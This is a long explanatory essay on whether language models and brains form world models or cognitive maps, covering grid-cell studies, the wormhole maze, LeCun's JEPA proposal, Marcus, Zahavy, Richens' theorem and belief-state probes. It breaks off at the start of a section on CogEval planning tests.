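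Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016) used a space of bird shapes instead of an arena. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* (Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves, 2020) describes the design. The birds differed only in the length of their necks and legs, so each bird was a point on a plane and a gradual change of shape was a path across it. Participants learned to match some of the birds with Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second and imagined the change continuing in the same direction for another four. They then chose the symbol they would have reached. The signal showed a six-fold pattern in regions very similar to those active during spatial navigation, and the pattern was consistent across sessions more than a week apart.

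Recordings from single neurons in rats provide more direct evidence, though for a simpler space. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats pressed a lever to start a tone of changing pitch and released the lever at a target pitch. Some neurons that behave like place cells or grid cells in an arena also fired at particular pitches.

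### Doubts about the six-fold signal

Later searches for the signal have had mixed results. According to a reviewer for the journal *eLife*, Zhang's *Spatially Periodic Computation in the Entorhinal-Hippocampal Circuit During Navigation* replicates the six-fold pattern in the entorhinal cortex for another abstract space. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* reports the pattern for emotions, but only in part of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers had also expected to find it in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are best established, but they did not, possibly because the scanner picks up a weaker signal from that region.

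Kaya and colleagues looked for the pattern in speech. Two frequencies are usually enough to tell vowels apart, so vowels also lie roughly on a plane. Italian speakers learned to distinguish 30 short glides between vowels, arranged like the spokes of a wheel, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. In the 19 people with usable data, no symmetry dominated, and an apparent seven-fold pattern came from two of them. This is weak evidence against the bird result, since each sound lasted only a quarter of a second and scalp electrodes are far from the entorhinal cortex.

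Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026), in *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*, looked for the six-fold grid signal in ordinary space. They registered their predictions in advance, then scanned 110 people while a virtual environment moved past them along a fixed route. They found no such signal, even in younger participants. The passive task may explain this, because carrying a rat around also disrupts the firing of its grid cells. The participants still learned where things were. When choosing among three pictures for each of seven objects, those under 40 got 6.4 right on average. People can evidently learn a fair amount about a place without producing a grid signal that a scanner can detect, although these participants may have recognised some of the pictures without using any map.

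It is also unclear how grid cells would produce the signal. *Can grid cells produce hexadirectional signals?* concludes that the standard analysis is insensitive to grid firing and can give false positives. In recordings from rats, the six-fold pattern appeared in the variance of the firing, so a scanner would detect it only if blood flow depended on firing in particular non-linear ways. Kerscher (2026), in *Grid-cell firing fields lack local sixfold symmetry*, tested whether each patch where a grid cell fires is itself slightly six-sided, and found no sign of this in 137 cells from one rat. Kerscher notes that in simulations the signal can come from grid cells that also prefer certain directions of movement, but *Can grid cells produce hexadirectional signals?* reports that such cells don't produce it in real recordings.

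Even a real signal might not be what people use to solve a task. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* reports a six-fold signal that rotated when the layout of a task rotated, but more slowly than people changed their behaviour, so something else must have guided them at first. The tasks also involve only a few features, as *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* points out, and it is hard to say what the two axes would be for an idea such as debt. The bird experiment is still reasonable evidence that people can treat a simple set of concepts as a space, but it doesn't establish that thought in general depends on grid cells.

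In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to everyday thinking by asking 1,100 people to tell the story of Cinderella or describe a daily routine. They used an OpenAI model to turn each statement into a vector, but these vectors reflected the story's order poorly. "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" had a similarity of about 0.75, while the ballgown and the carriage made of food, which come one after the other, scored about 0.25. The researchers then trained simple decoders to assign each statement to one of eight events in the story. People paused longer before a statement that was further from the previous one in this space of events.

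The decoders picked the right event from the same vectors more than 80% of the time, against about 10% by chance, so the vectors did contain the information, mixed in with much else. The model had also received each statement by itself, without the rest of the story. For these reasons, the result above may not mean that language models lack the maps that people have.

### A maze that cannot exist

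The bird experiment rests on the assumption that people have a coherent map of physical space. *Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a maze that no coherent map could represent. Participants in headsets walked freely through a virtual hedge maze containing eight objects, such as a well and a cactus. In one version, two corridors contained invisible "wormholes". Anyone who stepped through one arrived 6 or 10 metres away in the maze, turned by 90 degrees, with no visible jump. A control group learned the same maze without wormholes.

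The experiment compared three kinds of spatial knowledge. A *Euclidean map* gives every place a position in a single coordinate system. A *topological graph* records only which places connect to which. A *labelled graph* adds the approximate length of each path and the angle at each junction, but nothing forces these labels to agree with one another. In a labelled graph, three paths can form a triangle that nobody could draw. The three hypotheses predict different behaviour:

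| Kind of knowledge | Learning the wormhole maze | Choice of route | Direction of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean map | Harder than the normal maze | Shorter routes | Towards the object's true position |
| Topological graph | No harder | No preference for shorter routes | Unsystematic |
| Labelled graph | No harder | Shorter routes | Towards where the wormhole route leads |

After exploring the maze, participants practised walking from a home position to each object along paths without wormholes. By keeping track of their movements, they could have worked out where every object really was. In the test, they walked to one object and then had to reach another. Some did this inside the maze, while for others the hedges disappeared and they walked straight to where they remembered the second object being.

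The results fit the labelled graph. The wormhole group needed 1.77 practice trials per object and the control group 1.61, a difference small enough to be chance. When a wormhole offered a shorter way, participants took it 84% of the time. Their shortcuts missed the true direction by 37 degrees on average, close to the 45 degrees expected if they were following the wormhole route in their heads. The control group was off by 4 degrees.

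In effect, the wormhole group placed one object in two positions. They walked from home to an object without error, but headed for a different spot when they started from elsewhere. In a second experiment with 11 people, the wormholes often reversed the remembered order of neighbouring objects. Only one of the 31 people who learned the wormhole maze in the two experiments reported anything odd about it.

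Earlier work had already suggested that people know more than a list of routes. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, found that the routes and detours people most often took to a target were ones they had not travelled while learning. Other impossible mazes show that people can find a route to a target without being able to point to it accurately. Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, found that participants could usually find the shortest route even in mazes where an earlier study had found gross errors in pointing.

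Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, dispute that the wormhole results rule out a Euclidean map. They agree that people don't have an accurate one, but suggest that people may have a single, badly distorted map. To build such a map, they took the lengths and angles a walker would experience and arranged the places on a flat plane to match them as closely as possible. This map predicted the shortcuts about as well as the labelled graph did. Its average error was 15 degrees in the first experiment, against 12 for the graph, and 2 degrees in the second, against 6.

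Baumann and Mallot prefer the distorted map because each new measurement can improve the whole layout, and because the map scores much better than the graph on a standard statistical measure. Almost all of that advantage comes from counting 162 adjustable numbers for the graph and 82 for the map, although the graph's labels were taken from the maze, not fitted to people's behaviour. Their procedure also found two possible maps, and they used the one that matched the participants better even though it matched the maze's measurements less well. The dispute seems unresolved, and Houser (2025), in *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain*, thinks the truth is probably a combination of graph and map.

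### How consistent should a machine's map be?

On either account, the wormhole group would fail a test that required all their answers to fit one accurate layout. Yet they could find their way around and take new shortcuts, and they didn't notice anything wrong. So if a language model gives directions that don't fit on a single map, that doesn't show it lacks map-like knowledge or falls short of human intelligence. A system with a labelled graph can find detours, which was Tolman's main test. Researchers have found graph-like relations inside language models.

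But this is only a partial excuse. The wormhole group's knowledge was inconsistent because their maze was inconsistent. The control group learned a normal maze, and their shortcuts were accurate on average, although each person's attempts varied by about 28 degrees. A model that learned impossible streets from journeys through a real city would be making a different kind of error, because the city's layout is consistent. A fair test would give people and machines the same evidence about the same place, then compare them on detours as well as consistency.

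### Language and thought in different places

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that people can reason without language. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can hardly produce or understand a sentence. Yet they can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, reason about cause and effect, and work out what someone else believes. Brain imaging also shows that a network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly when people read or listen to sentences but little when they do sums, solve logic puzzles or read computer code. Conversely, some people speak fluently despite serious difficulties with reasoning.

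This is good evidence that an adult can think without a working language system, but it doesn't show that people could have learned to think as well without language. Most adults with aphasia learned arithmetic from people who talked to them, many years before their injury.

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) apply the separation to machines in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguish *formal competence*, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional competence*, the ability to use language to do things in the world. Recognizing that "the keys to the cabinet is missing" is ungrammatical takes formal competence. Working out that the speaker probably can't open the cabinet takes functional competence, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. Mahowald and colleagues judged that language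 models had become very good at formal competence but were still patchy at functional competence. Because the models they assessed are now old, this judgment has held up less well than the distinction itself.

In people, the language network handles sentences, while other systems handle logic, social understanding and maps. One could easily conclude that a language model must correspond to the language network alone, because it is trained on language, and that engineers will therefore have to add modules for the rest.

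The argument goes wrong in its second step, which compares a language model to the human language network. A language model is named for its training data, but that data contains far more than grammar, including worked sums, chess games, legal arguments and directions to the station. A model predicts the last line of a new sum better if it can do the sum, and nothing limits its weights to the functions of that brain network. The comparison is also doubtful because attention works much like the memory in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus.

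A division in the brain does not show that an engineer has to design the same division. Brains have to economise on energy and wiring, and language evolved late, when other systems were already in place. Mahowald and colleagues allow that modules could either be built in or emerge during training. If training alone can produce the separation, the brain evidence supports at most the functional claim, not the architectural one. Researchers can test whether training does this by disabling parts of a trained network. If disabling one part impairs grammar and disabling another impairs arithmetic, the network has developed separate modules through training.

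Brain research shows that people can be fluent without reasoning well, so fluent text from a machine is poor evidence that it can reason.

### Does a world model need a body?

Pezzulo and colleagues make a different biological argument, based on the order of learning. They argue that animals acquire world models by acting, and that people later attach words to these models. A child has usually handled things that break before learning the word "fragile". Developers of today's AI for robots often work in the opposite order, starting with a language model and adding images and actions afterwards.

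The brain's spatial system illustrates what Pezzulo and colleagues have in mind. Some of its activity patterns exist before an animal has explored anywhere, so the animal starts its map with these patterns and calibrates them against the world as it moves. Action also helps an animal work out causes. When it moves, its brain sends a copy of the motor command to its sensory systems, which can then discount the changes that the movement produced. The remaining changes are more likely to come from outside. Someone who only watches a recording has no such copy and has to work out causes in some other way.

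Pezzulo and colleagues also argue that animals choose their own experiences. A curious animal can look at whatever it is unsure about, whereas a model in its main phase of training gets data that people selected. Later, developers often let the model act and learn from the results, but usually for a much shorter time.

One reply is that very different systems can perform the same function, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. Craik's tide predictor is an example. People have written down much of what they learned by acting, including the results of experiments, so a network trained on text may learn some of the same structure indirectly. Pezzulo and colleagues concede much of this. They say that it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, that active and passive learning may arrive at similar representations of domains such as space, and that many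 biological details may be unnecessary.

The reply shows that another route is possible, but not that language models have found it. How likely they are to find it probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Text contains plenty of information about which cities are north of which and what happens to a dropped cup, but far less about how tightly to grip the cup, which people rarely put into words. The argument from bodily action is therefore more convincing for robots than for systems that work only in text.

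## The argument that predicting text is not enough, and LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun is more doubtful than most biologists about what a network can learn from text. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, and left in November 2025 to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun finds language models useful but thinks they will never lead to real intelligence. In a September 2026 keynote, he advised computer-vision researchers to stop working on language models (*Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, 雷峰网's Chinese translation). He bases this advice on arguments about data, errors and actions, some of which are much better than others.

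### A four-year-old's eyes and the text of the internet

In *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, written for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports LeCun's argument, based on data volume, that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. A typical large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, one byte for each of two million fibres, which adds up to 115 terabytes. By this estimate, a small child has received about as much raw data through the eyes as the model received from the internet.

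The two totals are nearly equal, which is odd support for an argument that text is scarce. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces an earlier version in which the child's total was 50 times that of the training text. LeCun was then assuming ten trillion tokens and ten bytes a second per nerve fibre. Training sets have since grown, and LeCun now assumes a tenth of that rate per fibre. Other estimates of the optic nerves' capacity, from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, would give the child between 7 and 72 terabytes. LeCun drew the same conclusion when the ratio was 50 as when it was close to 1, so the ratio can't be what supports it.

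The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's method of counting, a child who spent four years facing a blank wall would also receive 115 terabytes. Each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before, whereas people have already selected what goes into text. LeCun's reply, in Le's copy, is that self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting some parts of its data from others, needs redundancy. That is a fair point, since pure noise has no redundancy and nothing can be learned from it, but it shifts the argument from the amount of data to its structure. The argument then depends on whether general intelligence requires regularities that a child can see and that writers leave out. Children born blind receive none of the visual data and still learn to reason, so most of those terabytes can't be necessary, though these children do have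 touch, hearing and a body.

The argument also applies only to models trained solely on text. Many current models are trained on images too, and developers could add terabytes of video without adding a separate world model. So even if the argument is sound, it supports using more varied training data rather than changing the architecture.

LeCun's comparison of learning speeds is more persuasive. In the September keynote, he pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of driving recordings and still no car can drive itself everywhere without human help. The cars that come closest rely on a lot of hand engineering, including explicit world models, which is evidence for the engineering claim in driving. But the teenager also has 17 years of experience seeing and moving, so the 20 hours are only part of the learning.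 A language model likewise brings its earlier training to a new task, and in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on nearly every level. The gap in learning speed is clear for driving and housework, but it doesn't hold for every new task.

### Errors that multiply

In talks since 2023, LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long answers because they produce one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, independently of the other tokens, and no later token can bring it back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

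(1 − *e*)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

| Length of answer | *e* = 1% | *e* = 0.1% | *e* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | almost 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

The algebra is correct, but neither assumption describes a language model well. The risk of error is concentrated in a few decisions, such as which method to try, because most tokens in a proof or a program follow almost automatically from the ones before them. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 carry a 1% risk and the others carry none, the answer is correct 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 carried that risk.

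It matters even more that a model can recover from errors. Suppose that at each step a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability *e*, and a wrong one gets corrected with probability *r*. In the long run, the moves in the two directions balance, so the probability of being on track settles at

*r* / (*r* + *e*).

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that is 91%, however long the reasoning continues. A system can also make several attempts and check them. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. This helps only if there is a way to identify a correct attempt. Proof checkers and software tests can often do this, but nothing comparable exists for a historical essay.

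Developers let models write long chains of reasoning because this tends to make the final answer more accurate, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts. LeCun says these chains compensate for the network's inability to reason while it computes a single token. He may be right about a single token, but he concedes that the whole process can do better than its individual steps.

The formula would also apply to LeCun's alternative. A world model that predicts fifty steps ahead uses each prediction to make the next, so its errors can also build up, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' video model. Any system that works in steps needs some way to correct its errors, whether or not the steps are tokens.

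### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun's best argument, which is close to Craik's, is that an agent must predict the results of its actions to choose well in a new situation. Otherwise it can only repeat what worked before or what it has seen others do. Zhu similarly says that any generalist agent must learn how actions influence outcomes, but adds that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

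This argument supports the functional claim, since it does not specify where in the system the predictions must come from. A language model makes such a prediction when it correctly describes what will happen if someone pulls out the bottom book of a stack. Its answer may be too vague to guide a robot's hand, and the model may not use it when choosing what to do, but more training might fix both weaknesses. To conclude that a separate component is necessary, LeCun needs the further premise that predicting tokens is the wrong way to learn about a continuous, noisy world.

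### Marcus and the missing record of the situation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, also thinks that language models lack world models, but he means something more specific by the term. He means a lasting record of particular things that the system updates as they change, such as where each piece is in a particular chess game or who is in the room at a given point in a story. A language model may contain a lot of general knowledge about chess without keeping such a record of the current game.

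Chess is probably Marcus's best example. In 2025, he pointed out that language models could recite the rules and still make illegal moves. Another example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus argues in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that systems that fail with eight discs will not "solve physics".

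The chess example is better, because an illegal move by a player who knows the rules suggests that the player has lost track of the board. The Hanoi failure can be explained by occasional slips over many moves. Eight discs take at least 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, so a solver that understood the puzzle perfectly but slipped on 1% of moves and never corrected itself would finish without error only 8% of the time. A person solving it mentally would often fail too.

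Both examples involve old models, and it would be surprising if the best current ones still failed at an eight-disc tower, especially since a few lines of code can solve it. GPT-6.2's score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is broader evidence, because playing those games requires keeping track of their changing state. Marcus could reply that the game-state models Astra wrote in code are the sort of record that language models are said to lack. That reply would support the functional claim but not the architectural one, since no engineer supplied those game-state models. The 100% score also fits badly with Marcus's statement to Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that language models had reached "a point of diminishing returns".

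*Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, an earlier essay in this dispute, questions the standard itself. It argues that people have world models only in the loose sense in which they have utility functions, because their thinking is messy and approximates the formal ideal when it works well. It also puts Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. Participants in the wormhole maze navigated well with knowledge that no single accurate map could contain, which supports this objection. Still, chess players know where their pieces are, and a system that often loses track of them has a problem even if human knowledge is messy elsewhere.

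### Zahavy and Einstein's lift

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, looks for the gap at the other end of the scale, in scientific revolutions. It uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of inference into three kinds, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans:

- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white and these beans are from the bag, so they are white.
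- *Induction* infers a rule from cases. These beans are from the bag and they are white, so perhaps all the beans in the bag are white.
- *Abduction* proposes an explanation. These beans are white and the beans in the bag are white, so perhaps these came from the bag. In Zahavy's version, the explanation may also be a new rule.

Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack a mechanism for abduction. Zahavy's test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Zahavy rules out induction because Newton's theory left hardly any error to learn from. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its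 prediction errors would have gained almost nothing by replacing Newton's theory. Deduction couldn't supply the new principles either, because it starts from them.

Einstein found the central principle by imagining a physicist in a sealed lift accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. This feels just like gravity, and Einstein proposed that the two are locally equivalent. Zahavy calls this "embodied simulation" and concludes that AI needs a physically consistent world model in which it can intervene, for example by cutting the lift's cable. Zahavy argues that generating realistic video isn't enough, since a model may show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training videos.

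Zahavy concedes that a current language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915, could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might also have caught the error that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years, when they wrongly rejected nearly correct equations for failing to reproduce Newton's law in weak fields. The proposal covers only the physical sciences, since Zahavy allows that mathematics may need another kind of simulation.

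The argument is weakest in its step from Einstein's lift to the need for a simulator. Newton's mechanics already predicts what the physicist in the lift will see, so a simulator would only reproduce a known result. Einstein's insight was to treat the match between acceleration and gravity as a principle instead of a coincidence, and no simulator does that. He also had a clue in the published data, which showed an unexplained equality between inertial and gravitational mass. The thought experiment can also be conveyed in words, as people have done ever since.

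Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to a discovery by Max Planck that required no bodily imagination. In 1900, he solved a problem about the radiation from hot bodies by proposing that energy comes in amounts proportional to frequency, *E* = *h*ν. But Balani and Panda are no more optimistic about language models than Zahavy is. They argue that a system will revise its beliefs only if its errors carry a physical penalty, and that a transformer with fixed weights has no mechanism for this, whatever its size. That requirement seems too strong, because a proof checker can force a model to abandon a mistaken argument without any such penalty.

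*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested whether a model can drop its usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out, which is a small part of the leap. The study covered fourteen models. On one family of problems, three commercial models gave the usual answer in 106 of 108 cases where it was correct, and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 cases where it was not. So these models do not simply repeat the familiar answer. But the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to come up with them himself.

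Zahavy's general claim about abduction looks too strong. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that the AI system Co-Scientist has proposed research hypotheses, and that laboratories later confirmed selected predictions from them. Proposing a hypothesis to explain an observation is abduction in Peirce's ordinary sense. The narrower claim, that language models can't invent new foundations for a science, is still open. Inventing such foundations is also a very high bar for general intelligence, since hardly any humans have done it.

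### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative keeps self-supervised learning, the idea behind language-model training, but changes what the network predicts. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun recalls advocating self-supervised learning for many years. Language models are its greatest success so far. It works for text because a network can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no network can list every possible next frame of a video.

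Simpler methods predict a single frame, pixel by pixel, and they do this poorly when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A network that minimises its average squared error will predict the average of the two outcomes, an image with a faint ball on each side, although the real ball only rolls one way. Some details can't be predicted at all. LeCun's example is a camera pointed at the corner of a room, where the next frame may depend on whether somebody out of view walks in.

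A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) tries to avoid this problem by comparing summaries of the frames instead of the frames themselves:

1. An encoder turns the input *x*, such as the visible part of a video, into a vector *s*ₓ, its representation.
2. Another encoder turns the target *y*, such as a hidden or later part of the video, into a representation *s*ᵧ.
3. A predictor estimates *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ. It may also receive an action, such as a movement of a robot's arm.
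4. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and *s*ᵧ.

Because the network never has to reproduce the target itself, its encoders can leave out the flicker of leaves and keep the position of the car. But they could also leave out everything, a failure researchers call *collapse*. If both encoders produced the same vector for every input, the predictor would always be right but the representations would be useless. One common remedy is to make the target encoder a slowly updated copy of the input encoder, and to prevent training from changing it directly to make prediction easier. Another is to penalise the network when its representations of different inputs are too similar.

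A subtler problem is that unpredictable information may still be important. The roll of a die is unpredictable, but a player needs to know the result. An encoder that learns to discard whatever it can't predict may discard important information, so a JEPA needs a training objective that keeps the right amount of detail.

A trained JEPA that takes actions as input can plan. It encodes the current camera image and an image of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It runs many action sequences through the predictor and looks for one whose final predicted representation is close to that of the goal. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again, which limits how much errors build up. LeCun argues that a system that simply outputs its next token lacks this kind of search. A JEPA planner can also handle new goals without retraining, because it uses the goal only to compare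 predicted outcomes.

### V-JEPA 2 and the results of 2026

The most developed public example comes from LeCun's time at Meta. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network that first learned from video without information about actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) puts its training data at more than a million hours of internet video. On Something-Something v2, a test using short clips of people handling objects, a classifier that used the network's representations named the right action 77.3% of the time. On Epic-Kitchens-100, a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right action is among the top five guesses.

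The researchers then trained an action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could control robot arms to pick up and move objects in places that were not in its training data, without task-specific training or reward. LeCun argues for watching before acting partly because babies learn a good deal about the world in their first three months, when they can hardly grasp anything. Pezzulo and colleagues give action a larger role. V-JEPA 2 gives LeCun's view some support, because nearly all its training was passive.

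The robot planned with "given subgoals", so people had to supply the intermediate steps for longer tasks. The result is evidence for the engineering claim in short manipulation tasks, but it doesn't compare V-JEPA 2 with a language model on general problem-solving. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, and its researchers also connected its video encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. So a JEPA can be added to a language model as well as used as an alternative to one.

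The newer results are mostly theoretical or about representations. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May gave a proof supporting the JEPA target but also showed that current models remain brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero, in a study posted on 29 October, found that a small model well supplied with data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. This suggests that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to get good representations. But a better representation doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning or planning. And if the two models learned from different kinds of data, the difference could come from the data and not only the design.

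AMI Labs has not yet supplied the missing comparison. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* reports that, as of August 2026, the company had not released a product or any model weights. It had raised $1.03 billion in March, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, and planned to supply world models for healthcare software through an exclusive partnership with Nabla. LeCun, its executive chairman, told the BBC in July that AMI would refine its model for the rest of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

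FutureSearch estimated a 15% chance that a world model from AMI would beat leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, so the estimate isn't neutral. It is more telling that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, described world models as a complement to language models, not a replacement. His view is much closer to the engineering claim than LeCun's advice to abandon language models is.

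### What a competent agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) proved a mathematical counterpart to LeCun's claim that agents must predict the effects of their actions. They showed that any agent that performs well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An outsider can recover this model just by observing which actions the agent chooses for which goals.

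The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state must depend only on the current state and the action, and must not change over time. The agent is a *policy*, a rule that selects an action for a given goal and situation. The proof also assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal of up to *n* steps in a broad set, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

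To see how the recovery works, suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent succeeds if it steps left and the door then opens at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or if it steps right and the door then opens more than *k* times. If *k* is 50, a competent agent steps right, because the door will almost certainly open more than 50 times. If *k* is 90, it steps left. An observer who varies *k* finds that the agent switches at about 70, and can therefore estimate the probability of 0.7 from the agent's choices alone.

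Near 70, both options have a similar chance of success, so a slightly imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. This is why the recovered probability *p̂* can differ from the true one, *p*. The difference is at most

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the lever, with δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is competent at goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.007 if it is competent at goals of 10,001 steps. For single-step goals, the denominator is zero and the bound places no limit on the error, so an agent that only pursues the next outcome doesn't need a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state, agents that act partly at random, and less general agents.

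The theorem supports the functional claim fairly strongly. Under its assumptions, any system that is competent at long and varied goals must have information about what its actions do. But the system need only "contain" a model in a weak sense, because the theorem applies to any policy, however a machine stores it, even a gigantic table that lists the right action for every goal and situation. The theorem does not show that the agent simulates anything, that its model sits in an identifiable part, or that engineers have to design that part. If a language model became competent enough to meet the theorem's conditions, it would already contain a world model in this sense.

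The conditions are also strict enough to exclude an agent that does well on ordinary tasks but poorly on unusual ones. A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes could therefore give good directions without a coherent street map. Nobody has shown that a language model is nearly optimal for every real-world goal someone might give it.

### Beliefs about hidden states

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that act. A separate line of work asks what a network must keep track of when it only predicts. Suppose a story takes place either in a kitchen or in a garden, and the text never says which. The word "kettle" makes up 20% of the words in kitchen scenes and 2% in garden scenes. A reader who starts out undecided and then meets "kettle" should put the chance of a kitchen at

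0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.91.

If the scene changes with probability 0.1 after each word, the chance that the next word also comes from a kitchen is 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.83. The chance that it is "kettle" again is then 0.83 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 0.02, or about 17%. The reader can make the best possible predictions by carrying forward only this belief about the hidden scene, not the whole text.

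The belief can matter even when it does not affect the prediction of the next token. For example, a source might repeatedly emit two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a network that forgets the first bit cannot predict the third. Training a network to predict one token at a time can therefore reward it for keeping information it will need only later.

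In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs inside small transformers. They trained one on sequences from Mess3, an artificial source with three hidden states. A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For Mess3, the points that correct updating produces form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear probe to recover the correct beliefs from the network's activations, and its output closely resembled the predicted fractal. Networks that represented the beliefs more accurately also predicted the sequence better.

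The network received only tokens, and it would be hard to get that fractal by accident, so this is good evidence that next-token training can produce a record of hidden states that updates as new information arrives. That is close to what Marcus says language models lack. But the evidence comes from tiny networks and a source with three states, and a probe alone can't show that the network uses the beliefs. Optimal prediction requires only the beliefs that affect the text, so a network can predict optimally without learning what writers leave out.

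The hidden states are those of the process that generates the text, which includes the writers as well as the world they describe. A network trained on novels and news may need to track what an author believes or wants to sell, as well as what happened. Tracking a state is also not the same as planning, since the network in this experiment had no actions to choose between.

Both results show that, under some conditions, a successful system must contain certain information, which is the functional claim. Neither shows how the information gets there. Proving the architectural claim would require showing that a language model without an added component can't become competent enough for the theorem of Richens and colleagues to apply, or can't predict well enough to need the relevant beliefs. Neither paper tries to prove this, and the Mess3 experiment is a small example of ordinary training producing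 the structure without an added component.

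## Planning tests on graphs and grids: CogEval and its successors

Planning takes more than the prediction required of the Mess3 network, because an agent has to use what it knows about a place to choose a route it has never followed. In 2023, a group at Microsoft Research ran what seems to be the first systematic test of whether language models can do this, and even GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did badly. Later papers often cite the result as evidence that language models lack cognitive maps. But every model in that test is now obsolete, and later experiments suggest that the models failed more because they lacked suitable training and room to work through the problems than because they lacked a map.

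### From picture sequences to text

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, took their tasks from experiments on human learning and planning, in which people watched videos or stepped through sequences of images. The researchers rewrote the tasks as text, so the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

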